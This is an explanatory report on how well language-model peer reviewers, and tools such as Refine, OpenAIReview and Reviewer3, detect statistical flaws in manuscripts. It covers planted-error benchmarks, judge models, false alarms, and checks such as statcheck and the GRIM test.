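# How well language-model peer reviewers detect statistical flaws in manuscripts

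## What are the four statistical flaws, and what can a reader see of each in a manuscript?

In peer review, journals and conferences ask other researchers to check a manuscript before publishing it. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this checking. A model reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads a manuscript and writes a referee report or a list of problems. Authors run model reviewers on their own drafts, and several large venues have built them into their official review process.

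Much of what a referee should catch in an empirical paper is statistical. This report covers four flaws: reported numbers that contradict each other, studies too small to reliably detect the effect in question, p-values that bunch just under 0.05, and analytic choices that researchers made after seeing the results and did not report. No published study appears to have tested model reviewers on all four together, so the evidence comes from studies that each cover only some of them. The flaws also differ widely in how much evidence of them appears in the manuscript, which should affect how hard each is to find.

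### The p-value, effect size and power

RealKM's *Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research* illustrates the p-value with a small trial. Doctors match five pairs of similarly ill patients and, within each pair, randomly give one patient the new treatment and the other the current one. The null hypothesis is that the treatments are equally good, so each has a 50-50 chance of doing better in any pair. If that is true, the probability that the new treatment does better in all five pairs is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. This is the p-value if the doctors observe that result.

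A p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Etz, in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, takes this definition from the American Statistical Association (ASA) and stresses that a p-value describes data, given a hypothesis. The 0.03 is therefore not the probability that the two treatments are equally good, although people often read it that way.

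By convention, many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. One of the ASA's six principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), is that conclusions should not be based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Authors still have good reason to want a p-value below 0.05, since significant results are easier to publish.

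Effect size is the size of the difference. In the trial, it is the share of pairs in which the new treatment does better, with 50% meaning no effect. The p-value does not measure effect size. If the new treatment did better in 60 of 100 pairs, the p-value would also be about 0.03, but the effect would be much weaker than if it did better in five of five.

Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. With five pairs, the result is significant only if the new treatment does better in all five, because four or more wins would happen by chance 19% of the time. Suppose the new treatment really does better in 80% of pairs, which is a big effect. It would then win all five pairs in only 33% of such trials (0.8⁵), so the doctors would miss the effect about two times out of three.

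The 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour the new treatment. A two-sided test treats five straight losses as equally extreme, which doubles the p-value to 0.06, so the result is no longer significant. Either test can be defensible, provided the doctors choose before they look at the data.

### Four flaws, sorted by the evidence on the page

Suppose the doctors write that the new treatment did better in four of five pairs, p = 0.03. Recomputing the p-value from those counts gives 0.19. The reported p-value is an inconsistent statistic, which is a number that cannot be right given other numbers in the same paper. It is also a decision inconsistency, because correcting it moves the result from below 0.05 to above it. A reader can find this flaw using arithmetic and the numbers on the page, without medical knowledge or access to the data.

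This proof shows that at least one number is wrong, but not which one (perhaps the treatment won all five pairs and "four" is a typing error). The reader also has to know which test the doctors ran. Five wins out of five with p = 0.06 is correct for a two-sided test, but looks like a mistake to someone who assumes the test was one-sided.

A manuscript can describe an underpowered design without contradicting itself. A reader can see the sample size but has to judge which effect size is plausible. The five-pair trial has 33% power if the true win rate is 80%, and 77% if it is 95%, so two careful referees could disagree about whether the trial was too small without either making an arithmetical error. They can base the effect size on earlier studies or on the smallest benefit that would matter to a patient, and sometimes the authors supply it. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* quotes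 the sixth edition of the American Psychological Association's publication manual, which tells authors to take power seriously and to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. When authors follow that advice and publish their power calculation, a referee can see the effect size they assumed and dispute it.

P-values clustered just under 0.05 are weaker evidence still. A paper might report five experiments with p-values of 0.041, 0.044, 0.046, 0.048 and 0.049. Any one of these would be unremarkable, but five together are odd. Real effects in reasonably large studies mostly produce much smaller p-values, and when there is no effect, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one in a hundred falls between 0.04 and 0.05. The authors may have kept adjusting the analysis until each result fell below 0.05, but luck or leaving non-significant experiments out of the paper could produce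 the same pattern. The cluster therefore gives a reader reason for suspicion, how much depending on the number of p-values, but the manuscript alone can't prove what caused it.

Undisclosed flexibility means choices among outcomes, exclusions, models or stopping points that authors make after seeing results and do not report. Using such choices to reach a significant result, knowingly or not, is usually called p-hacking. Suppose the doctors had enrolled six pairs, the new treatment lost in one, and they found a reason to drop that pair. Dropping it lowers the one-sided p-value from 0.11, for five wins out of six, to 0.03, for five out of five. Or suppose they ran a two-sided test on five pairs, saw p = 0.06, and switched to a one-sided test. In either case the finished manuscript reports five pairs, five wins and a matching p-value, so a referee could recompute every number and find nothing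 wrong.

The manuscript might be missing a disclosure. Some authors cite a preregistration, a dated public plan of their hypotheses and analyses filed before collecting data, and some state that they have reported every measure and exclusion. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted a flaw of this kind in a psychology paper only by deleting the preregistration disclosures and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system in that test mentioned the omission. Plenty of honest papers carry no such statement, so its absence justifies little more than a question to the authors. Stronger evidence lies outside the manuscript, in the preregistration itself, a trial registry or the raw data.

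### Why the order should predict difficulty

A reviewer can find inconsistent statistics using the manuscript alone, by recomputing the reported numbers and comparing the results. Judging power also requires an assumption from outside the paper. To judge whether p-values cluster suspiciously, the reviewer has to collect them from the whole manuscript and know what they would look like if nothing were wrong. To suspect undisclosed flexibility, the reviewer has to notice that something is missing or look outside the manuscript. By this reasoning, any reviewer, human or machine, should do best on inconsistent statistics and worst on undisclosed flexibility.

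That prediction is about what a reviewer can establish, and the flaws that are easiest to prove are not always the easiest to notice. Anyone can see that five pairs is a small sample, and a referee can say so without calculating anything, but a wrong p-value looks like a right one until somebody recomputes it. Human referees may therefore do worse on the flaw that is easiest to prove, because they do not check. A language model should be able to make that check, at least if it has a calculator.

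A reviewer who says every paper's sample is too small will flag every underpowered study, but will also wrongly flag every adequately powered one. There is more room for such false accusations with flaws further down the ordering, because the manuscript contains less that could disprove them.

*AI-assisted peer review* (Babker, 2026), a narrative review of 51 sources, gives some indirect support for the ordering. It concludes that models can be useful on checklist-like tasks in selected settings, but that their agreement with human reviewers is substantially weaker on methodology and on judgments that depend on context. Agreement with humans is a poor measure of how well models detect flaws, though, because a model that caught a bad p-value the referees had overlooked would count as disagreeing with them.

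### What a model reviewer is

The simplest kind is a single prompt that gives a language model the whole paper and asks for all the problems it can find. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the zero-shot baseline and compares it with systems that break the work into steps.

One of those systems is OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from a University of Chicago group (not the company OpenAI). It splits the paper into passages of roughly equal length and checks them one at a time, each against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper so far. The prompt contains a fixed list of checks, including formula errors, overstated claims and methods too vague to reproduce. The system then merges duplicate comments. Another system, 'coarse (the apostrophe is part of the name), uses one model call for the whole paper and others for the separate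 sections in parallel, then filters the results in an editing pass. Reviewer3 is a commercial product whose model and prompts are not public.

These designs probably affect how well a system detects the four flaws. OpenAIReview keeps a running summary so that it can spot, for example, a symbol on page 12 that conflicts with a definition on page 3. The summary stores notation, definitions, equations, theorems, assumptions and claims. P-values are not on that list, so the model could miss a cluster of them spread over five experiments because it never has all five values in its context together. A single prompt at least gives the model the whole paper at once.

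Other systems can run code. The clearest example is the one Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It reviews a paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the evaluations and correctness stages, the model has a Python interpreter, so it can calculate p-values and statistical power that a language model without one would have to estimate. In the significance stage, it can search the web and is instructed to cite only work published at relevant venues. The system then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

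A Python interpreter can't correct input that the model has misread. Errors in reading equations and tables were among the complaints from people who received the AAAI-26 reviews, and many of the numbers in a consistency check come from tables. Web search could in principle lead a model to a preregistration, but the AAAI system used it to search the literature.

### Where journals and conferences use them

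The most prominent arrangement at journals is in economics. In *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, an August 2026 notice to members of the American Economic Association (AEA), Rousseau (2026) reported a partnership with Refine, a commercial tool that looks for technical errors. The AEA's journals will run it on papers that have received a "revise and resubmit" decision or are under serious consideration for one. Rousseau says the journals will use it only as a technical check, not to assess a paper's importance or screen submissions en masse. Authors see the output and decide which suggestions to act on.

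Refine says the Econometric Society has also signed up, in an announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026). Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, claims in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) that the tool finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. Both claims come from the vendor, and Golub's figure comes with no breakdown of how many of the problems were statistical or how many were real.

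Biswas and colleagues report that at AAAI-26, a computer science conference, all 22,977 papers in the full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews carried no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) confirms that humans made all the decisions. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system, and human reviewers will see the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

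The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its tool to authors instead. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 programme in which Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. Only the authors saw the comments. A survey afterwards drew 869 responses, and 31% of respondents with experimental results said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. This measures the tool's influence more than its accuracy. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) offered the same tool in September 2026. Its organisers, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, warned authors in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that the tool may flag correct statements as errors and miss actual flaws.

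Venues are stricter about human referees' own use of chatbots. ICML assigned each of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. Policy A bans the use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allows them for understanding a paper and polishing the review, but not for identifying strengths and weaknesses. Asking a model to look for statistical errors would apparently break either policy. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help if the reviewer discloses it. According to Babker, the US National Institutes of Health has prohibited generative AI in its own peer review since 2023 for confidentiality reasons. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set up an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work unassisted, with open-ended access to a model, or with structured guidance on how to use it.

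None of these venues presents its tool specifically as a check for the four flaws. The publisher PLOS comes closer. It says that journal staff can use AI to query problematic statistical analyses and departures from preregistration, among other things, and that human reviewers address such issues inconsistently. The tools at the big conferences are the least relevant to the four flaws, because machine-learning papers tend to report benchmark scores where a psychology or medical paper would report a p-value.

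## How is detection tested with planted flaws, and how much do current models find?

Researchers deliberately add errors to a finished paper and measure what share of these planted flaws a model reviewer reports. This share is the detection rate, which computer scientists usually call recall. Researchers plant the flaws because real manuscripts don't come with a complete list of their errors, which they would need to count how many a reviewer misses.

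Liu and Shah (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *ReviewerGPT?*, using 13 short papers that each contained one deliberate error. They collected three GPT-4 responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of the three caught the error. GPT-4 succeeded on 7 of the 13 papers. The other six did not include full proofs of their claims, so GPT-4 could not find the error by following the argument and would have needed outside knowledge. Eight other models of the time, including Bard and LLaMa, found none of the errors.

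Thirteen papers are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval around 7 of 13 runs from 29% to 77%). Later studies have planted hundreds or thousands of errors, mostly by having language models write them, but this method also adds ways for the results to be wrong.

### Choosing papers and planting errors

Testers first need papers that the model has not seen, because it might otherwise notice a change from memory instead of by reading. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used papers from the 2025 ICML conference that first appeared online after January 2025, when the stated training data of four of their five models had already ended. They concede that this is no guarantee, because companies may train a model on newer text after the stated cutoff. A model with web search can also look up the original and compare. Litvak picked his ten psychology papers for variety, open licences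 and convenient file format, not for being new, so some may well have been in the training data.

Researchers then plant the flaws by altering or deleting text. In a typical alteration, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) adds "(p = 0.08)" to a sentence that claims a significant improvement. Deletions are subtler. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needs from one paper, and removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome from another. He turned to deletions because the models caught his first set of errors too easily for the test to distinguish one model from another.

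Xi and colleagues filtered out easy errors. They asked a language model to list a paper's central claims and write, for each claim, an error that would undermine it. A fresh copy of the same model removed errors that looked too easy, then tried to find the remaining ones in the text. They also discarded any error it found. Only 468 of the 9,154 errors written by GPT-5 (5%) passed both filters, compared with 1,287 of the 4,025 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro (32%). Keeping one error per paper left a test set of 713 errors.

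This filtering makes the test hard, but because it keeps only errors that a model missed, a low detection rate is weak evidence of how many ordinary mistakes the same model would catch. GPT-5 still found 31% of the errors in its own set, although a fresh copy of GPT-5 had missed all of them during filtering. Luck probably explains part of that, since a model's answers vary from run to run. The final scoring was also more generous than the filter's.

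Someone then has to confirm that each planted flaw is a real flaw that a reader could detect. Nguyen and colleagues had a second model do this with a four-question checklist. The model kept an error only if something else in the paper contradicted the new text, or if the new text was plainly bad method on its own. One of the researchers then checked 40 of the errors it kept by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous, and 2 not errors. Human checkers working with Xi and colleagues accepted 110 of 118 errors. Litvak only spot-checked his 100 errors, and he says a few may be wrong. Planted flaws that aren't real errors lower scores, because a reviewer that sensibly ignores one is marked as having missed it.

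Clues left by the editing, by contrast, raise scores because they make planted flaws easier to find. When a language model rewrites one sentence in a paragraph, the change is often noticeable. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked people to read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers rated 34% as not following coherently from the neighbouring sentences and 8% as obviously machine-written. Some of the number edits made by Nguyen and colleagues produced garbled expressions such as 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶, which a reader can spot without understanding the paper.

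### Collecting reviews and matching comments to flaws

A reviewer that lists more problems or highlights longer passages is more likely to hit the planted error. Xi and colleagues therefore allowed each model at most ten passages, ranked by importance, and capped the length of each. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with up to ten guesses. Its top three guesses found 19.2%, and its first guess was right 9.0% of the time.

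Even with guesses capped at ten, models that listed more passages had an advantage. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.8%, about half of GPT-5's figure, but it typically offered only four passages where GPT-5 offered nine. On the top three guesses the scores were much closer, at 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2% for GPT-5. Much of the gap at ten guesses therefore came from the number of passages each model listed rather than its skill at finding flaws.

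Scores also depend on which output is graded. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, in which a system got credit only if its finished review listed the error as a weakness. The best system got credit for 27% of the errors, and three others for between 15% and 21%. In some failures, the system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review. When a model is asked for a balanced referee report, its score therefore depends on which problems it chooses to include as well as which it detects.

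The next step is to decide whether a comment describes the planted flaw or only something close to it. Because there can be thousands of comments, most studies use another language model, known as a judge, to do this. The choice of judge can change the result substantially. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had o3, an OpenAI model, look for known errors in 245 papers. The measured detection rate was 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 50.2% with o3 itself judging the same lists of problems. In one case, a reviewer had pointed to a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, and the known error was in equation 13. The Gemini judge rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation. Zhang and Abernethy ended up counting an error as found only when both judges agreed, which gave 48.2%.

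An unchecked judge could therefore shift a model's score by 30 percentage points, more than the gap between most of the models tested. Checking a judge is not that hard. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human verdicts on 253 cases. It recognised 62 of the 63 errors that people said a model had found, and wrongly gave credit in 6 of the 190 cases where people said the model had missed the error. Teo and colleagues' judge correctly answered "no" 99.9% of the time on papers with no planted flaws, but on flawed papers it overlooked about 13% of the flaws their own system had correctly caught. Nguyen and colleagues made the judge's task easier by first requiring the comment to quote the altered passage. Litvak used a language model to match comments to errors and spot-checked only a few of its decisions.

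### Reading a detection rate

If a researcher plants one flaw in each of 25 papers and a model reviewer reports 15 of the flaws, its detection rate is 60%. With so few papers, the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so the reviewer could miss most flaws or catch three out of four. If another model caught 18 of the 25, that would be weak evidence that it was better.

The calculation treats the 25 flaws as independent. If the researcher had put five flaws into each of five papers, the real uncertainty would probably be larger, because a reviewer that handles one paper's subject and notation well will tend to catch several of its flaws together. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers instead of individual errors to calculate their intervals.

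Even a precise detection rate doesn't show how often a reviewer reports flaws that aren't there. Suppose the planted flaw was too small a sample, and the researcher now gives the same reviewer the 25 original papers, whose samples are large enough. If the reviewer complains about sample size in 12 of them, its false-alarm rate is 48%, and its complaints are very weak evidence of a real flaw. If it complains about only one, the rate is 4%.

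For an editor, a 48% false-alarm rate is much worse than a 4% rate, even if the reviewer detects 60% of flawed papers in both cases. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions have the flaw. The reviewer correctly flags 12 of them at either rate. At the 48% rate, it also flags about 38 of the 80 sound papers, so only 24% of its flags are correct. At the 4% rate, it flags about three sound papers, and 79% of its flags are correct.

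A complete test needs clean copies, meaning the same papers without the planted flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes them, but most studies don't. Without them, a model that answers yes for almost every paper would get a nearly perfect score on a yes/no test. In an extreme case, Gemma 3 27B did answer yes for almost every article when *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three freely downloadable models whether published articles contained "clear errors".

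Papers without planted flaws often contain real ones. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Most of the reported mistakes were minor, but when people checked a sample, most were real. A comment on an unaltered passage may therefore be a false alarm or a correct detection, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which. The need for expert judgment is probably why so many studies report only the detection rate.

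### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Among recent benchmarks, Litvak's uses papers most like those in which the four flaws usually appear. Working with Claude, he listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology, covering statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisation. The list draws on checklists such as INSPECT-SR, a tool for spotting untrustworthy clinical trials. He then planted 100 errors from the list, ten in each of ten papers, and ran the papers through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and through the commercial tools Refine and Reviewer3.

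| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
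| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3 the fewest, 30. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. The table supports this warning, since extra reasoning appears to help GPT-5.5 catch five more errors but make GPT-5.4 catch four fewer.

Ranking the systems by the number of comments they wrote (the middle column) gives the same order as ranking them by errors caught, except that the two GPT-5.5 runs swap places. GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote about 70 comments per paper. Litvak notes this trend, and also that nobody assessed whether the other comments were right, so he has no false-alarm rate for any system. Some of those comments will have been good ones, since the original papers surely had problems of their own. But an author who receives 70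 comments has to read all of them to find the six or seven that match planted errors. The table can't show whether GPT-5.5 caught more errors than Reviewer3 because it is better at detecting them or just because it wrote more comments.

Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions, including the removal of the preregistration disclosures. A deletion often leaves no contradiction in the text, whereas an altered sentence may contradict another sentence in the paper.

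Refine, which the economics journals have adopted, came sixth overall. Litvak found it among the best at methodological design, statistical errors and internal consistency, and among the weakest at causal inference and incomplete reporting. Of all the systems, it also caught the most errors that the best single model had missed. It costs about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

The benchmark has 100 errors across 62 categories, an average of fewer than two per category. It can roughly rank systems on psychology papers as a whole, but it has too few errors per category to estimate a detection rate for, say, underpowered designs.

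### Thousands of errors across eight fields

Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics, applied statistics and pure mathematics. The errors fall into four groups: small edits to equations, false claims, broken steps in an argument, and flaws in design or analysis. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reviewed only 24 of the papers because running them on all 74 was too expensive.

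OpenAIReview, the tool that reads a paper passage by passage, did best when running on GPT-5.5. It caught 71.6% of the errors (95% interval 66% to 77%), compared with 59.8% (52% to 67%) for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. The table gives the best version of each system, in percent.

| System | All errors | Design and analysis | Claims | Reasoning | Equation edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
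| Single prompt, GPT-5.5 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 'coarse, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.7 | 26.3 | 19.6 | 40.0 | 16.0 |

The design-and-analysis column looks the most relevant to the four statistical flaws, and its 85.2% is far above the figure for wrong equations. If flaws get harder to find as the manuscript contains less evidence of them, design flaws should have scored lower than wrong equations. The kinds of design flaw that Nguyen and colleagues planted explain the high score. These were reversed cause and effect, misread results, and p-hacking. The paper's example of a misread result is a sentence that calls a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence against the null hypothesis. Its example of p-hacking is a sentence in which the researchers say that they ran the experiment with several random seeds and reported the best run.

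Real p-hackers do not usually write down what they did. The checklist made openly described flaws almost inevitable, since it ruled out any error without concrete evidence in the paper. A high score here shows that GPT-5.5 recognises bad practice when a paper openly describes it, which is useful because authors sometimes describe a practice without knowing it is bad. The score isn't evidence about choices that authors don't report. The group also has no category for studies that are too small.

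Nguyen and colleagues suggest that review systems score higher than a bare model (71.6% against 59.8%) because they get the model to write more comments, which would not require it to read more carefully. On a separate set of poorly rated machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 wrote about 22 comments per paper inside OpenAIReview and about 7 with a single prompt. The 12-point gain may still justify three times as many comments, depending on how many of the extra ones are wrong, but the benchmark did not measure that. The closest evidence is from users of the public version of OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, who gave 407 comments a thumbs-up and 283 a thumbs-down. A language model sorted the disliked comments and classified 109 as false alarms. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, however, so these votes are weak evidence about the rest.

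Reviewer3 and coarse score very poorly in this comparison, partly because they try to report only the few points that matter most. A human referee who did the same would also score badly on a test with dozens of planted errors per paper.

I would be wary of treating the nearly equal top scores in the two benchmarks, 71% and 71.6%, as confirmation of each other, although Litvak calls the findings very similar. His figure is for GPT-5.5 on its own, and the comparable figure from Nguyen and colleagues is 59.8%. The benchmarks also used different errors, fields and scoring. The results for Reviewer3, 30% and 26.5%, are a better match because both benchmarks at least tested the same product.

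Neither benchmark includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026. Litvak ran his tests between March and June 2026, and Nguyen and colleagues tested models with reasoning mode switched off. The newer models may do better, but newer versions do not always score higher. In Litvak's table, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors, and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59 while writing about a third more comments.

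### Pooling several models

Both studies found that different models miss different errors. Together, the general-purpose models in Litvak's test caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised this to 93. Running the same model three times did not help, so the gain from combining models seems to come from differences between them and not just from extra attempts. Nguyen and colleagues combined six models inside OpenAIReview and reached 83.3%, 11.7 points above GPT-5.5 alone (95% interval, 8 to 15 points).

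Pooling also increases the number of comments. The eleven runs in Litvak's table produced 3,641, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. False alarms accumulate too. If six models each raise a given false alarm on 10% of sound papers, independently of one another, at least one of them will raise it on 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). In practice models share some of their mistakes, so the figure would be lower, but it cannot fall below the rate of the worst model in the pool. An editor could reduce false alarms by keeping only the points that at least two models raise, but this would also lose part of the gain from pooling, which consists of errors that only one model caught.

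For now, 93 out of 100 suggests that most of these errors can be found by at least one current model. To get that coverage, an editor would need a way to sort the good comments from the bad, which neither study provides.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A detection rate on planted errors matters to an editor only if real manuscripts contain similar errors, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, and Litvak spread his planted errors across categories without regard to frequency. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when language models write the errors, they may favour mistakes that other language models notice, which would inflate the scores.

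Teo and colleagues tested the same system on planted and real errors. Their reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, reads a paper three times before commenting. Given four attempts, it caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claims. They then tried it on papers that authors had withdrawn from a preprint server after discovering a serious error. It found 16% of these errors when the review had to name the exact problem the authors gave, and 26% when a similar concern was enough.

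Planting does not explain all of this large drop. The withdrawn papers come mostly from mathematics and physics, while Teo and colleagues built their system for machine-learning papers. Authors' explanations for a withdrawal can also be too vague to match against the system's output. One notice mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9, and although the system had flagged the proof of that lemma, the judge did not count it as an exact match.

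Zhang and Abernethy built the collection of withdrawn papers, whose errors are natural rather than planted. They started with 6,018 papers withdrawn for critical errors and kept 1,225 for which the authors had clearly stated what was wrong and a reader could in principle find the error in the manuscript. On a random fifth of these, o3's detection rate was 48.2%. The selection excluded errors that need outside data or code to detect, so models would presumably do worse on the full set of withdrawn papers.

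On this collection, o3 scored about 50% as a reviewer and the system built by Teo and colleagues scored about 16%, with o3 as the judge in both cases. The difference in models surely explains part of the gap. The task may explain another part, because Zhang and Abernethy asked for up to five critical errors, while Teo and colleagues asked for a full review with strengths, questions and a score.

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. Zhang and Abernethy estimate it at only 29.5% for o3, but the judges were again language models, and both had to agree before a problem counted. In Bianchi and colleagues' study, people checked all 316 mistakes that the team's GPT-5 checker had reported in 60 published machine-learning papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

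That is the best human-checked figure for natural errors in these studies, but the people who did the checking were the researchers who had built the tool. The tool also had an easier job than a referee. It looked only for mistakes with a definite right answer, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that disagree with the text, and was told not to comment on experimental design. GPT-5 then removed doubtful reports before anyone saw them. The researchers thought that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect a paper's results or how readers understand them.

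Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, including simple miscalculations and typos in formulas. The checker, which uses GPT-5, found 60% of them. The same model found 39.1% of the errors in the test by Xi and colleagues, who had deliberately removed the easy ones. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but the gap of about 20 points shows that a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the errors.

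Studies of naturally occurring errors provide less evidence about the four statistical flaws than these percentages suggest. The withdrawn papers are mostly in mathematics and physics, and the published ones are all in machine learning. A checker with 83% precision on wrong formulas might do as well on wrong p-values, since checking either comes down to arithmetic. But these studies don't show how it would do on a psychology experiment with too few participants, and its instructions told it not to look for that kind of flaw.

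## Can models catch reported statistics that contradict each other, and do they beat statcheck?

Inconsistent statistics should be the easiest of the four flaws to detect, and psychologists already have a free program, statcheck, that checks for them. It uses no language model and takes seconds per paper. A model reviewer is only worth using here if it catches errors that statcheck misses or raises fewer false alarms.

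The planted-error benchmarks don't give a separate detection rate for wrong p-values, so the best evidence comes from authors' own errors. Using these at least avoids the question of whether planted errors are realistic.

### How statcheck works

Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote statcheck in the programming language R. According to *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015), the program converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .04". Here, t is a test statistic, which measures how large a difference is relative to the random variation in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size (comparing two groups of 15 people gives 28). These two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck can recalculate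 it and compare the result with the reported value.

Suppose a manuscript contains t(28) = 2.20, p = .01. The two-sided p-value should be about 0.036, so the reported one is wrong, but the result is still significant because both values are below 0.05. Now suppose it contains t(28) = 1.90, p = .04. The recalculated p-value is about 0.068, so a result reported as significant isn't. This is a decision inconsistency, which statcheck's developers also call a gross inconsistency.

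Statcheck allows for rounding before it flags anything. A t-value printed as 1.90 could be anything from 1.895 to 1.905, which gives p-values between about 0.067 and 0.069, so rounding can't explain the reported .04. Rounding matters more when authors print fewer decimals. Nuijten and colleagues use the example t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The p-value for exactly 2.0 is 0.055, but the true t-value could be as high as 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

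By default, statcheck assumes tests are two-sided. An optional setting searches the article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" and, if it finds any of them, accepts p-values that would be correct for a one-sided test. This is quite lenient, since the word can be anywhere in the article. For example, statcheck would accept t(28) = 1.90, p = .03, which is correct for a one-sided test, even if the article mentioned one-sided tests only in an unrelated experiment.

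### Means that cannot exist

Many papers report means without a test statistic that statcheck could use. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) to check the means directly. Suppose 20 people answer one question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.48. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too, but 20 × 3.48 is 69.6. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers could give 3.48.

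Pleunes (2025) explains the limits of the test in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. For means printed to two decimals, the test only works with fewer than 100 answers, because with 100 or more the possible means lie so close together that none can be ruled out. The checker also has to know how many questions went into each score. If the 20 people each answered two questions, their 40 answers could total 139, giving a mean of 3.475, which rounds to 3.48. Brown and Heathers once mistook correctly reported averages of several questions for impossible means.

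### How common the errors are

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. It found 258,105 results it could check, in 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one decision inconsistency, meaning an inconsistency that changed whether the result was statistically significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision inconsistencies.

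*Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* gives higher figures from a smaller sample. An automated check found an inconsistent p-value in 63% of articles and a decision inconsistency in 20.5%. The share of articles with inconsistencies varied widely by journal and was lowest in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, at 24%.

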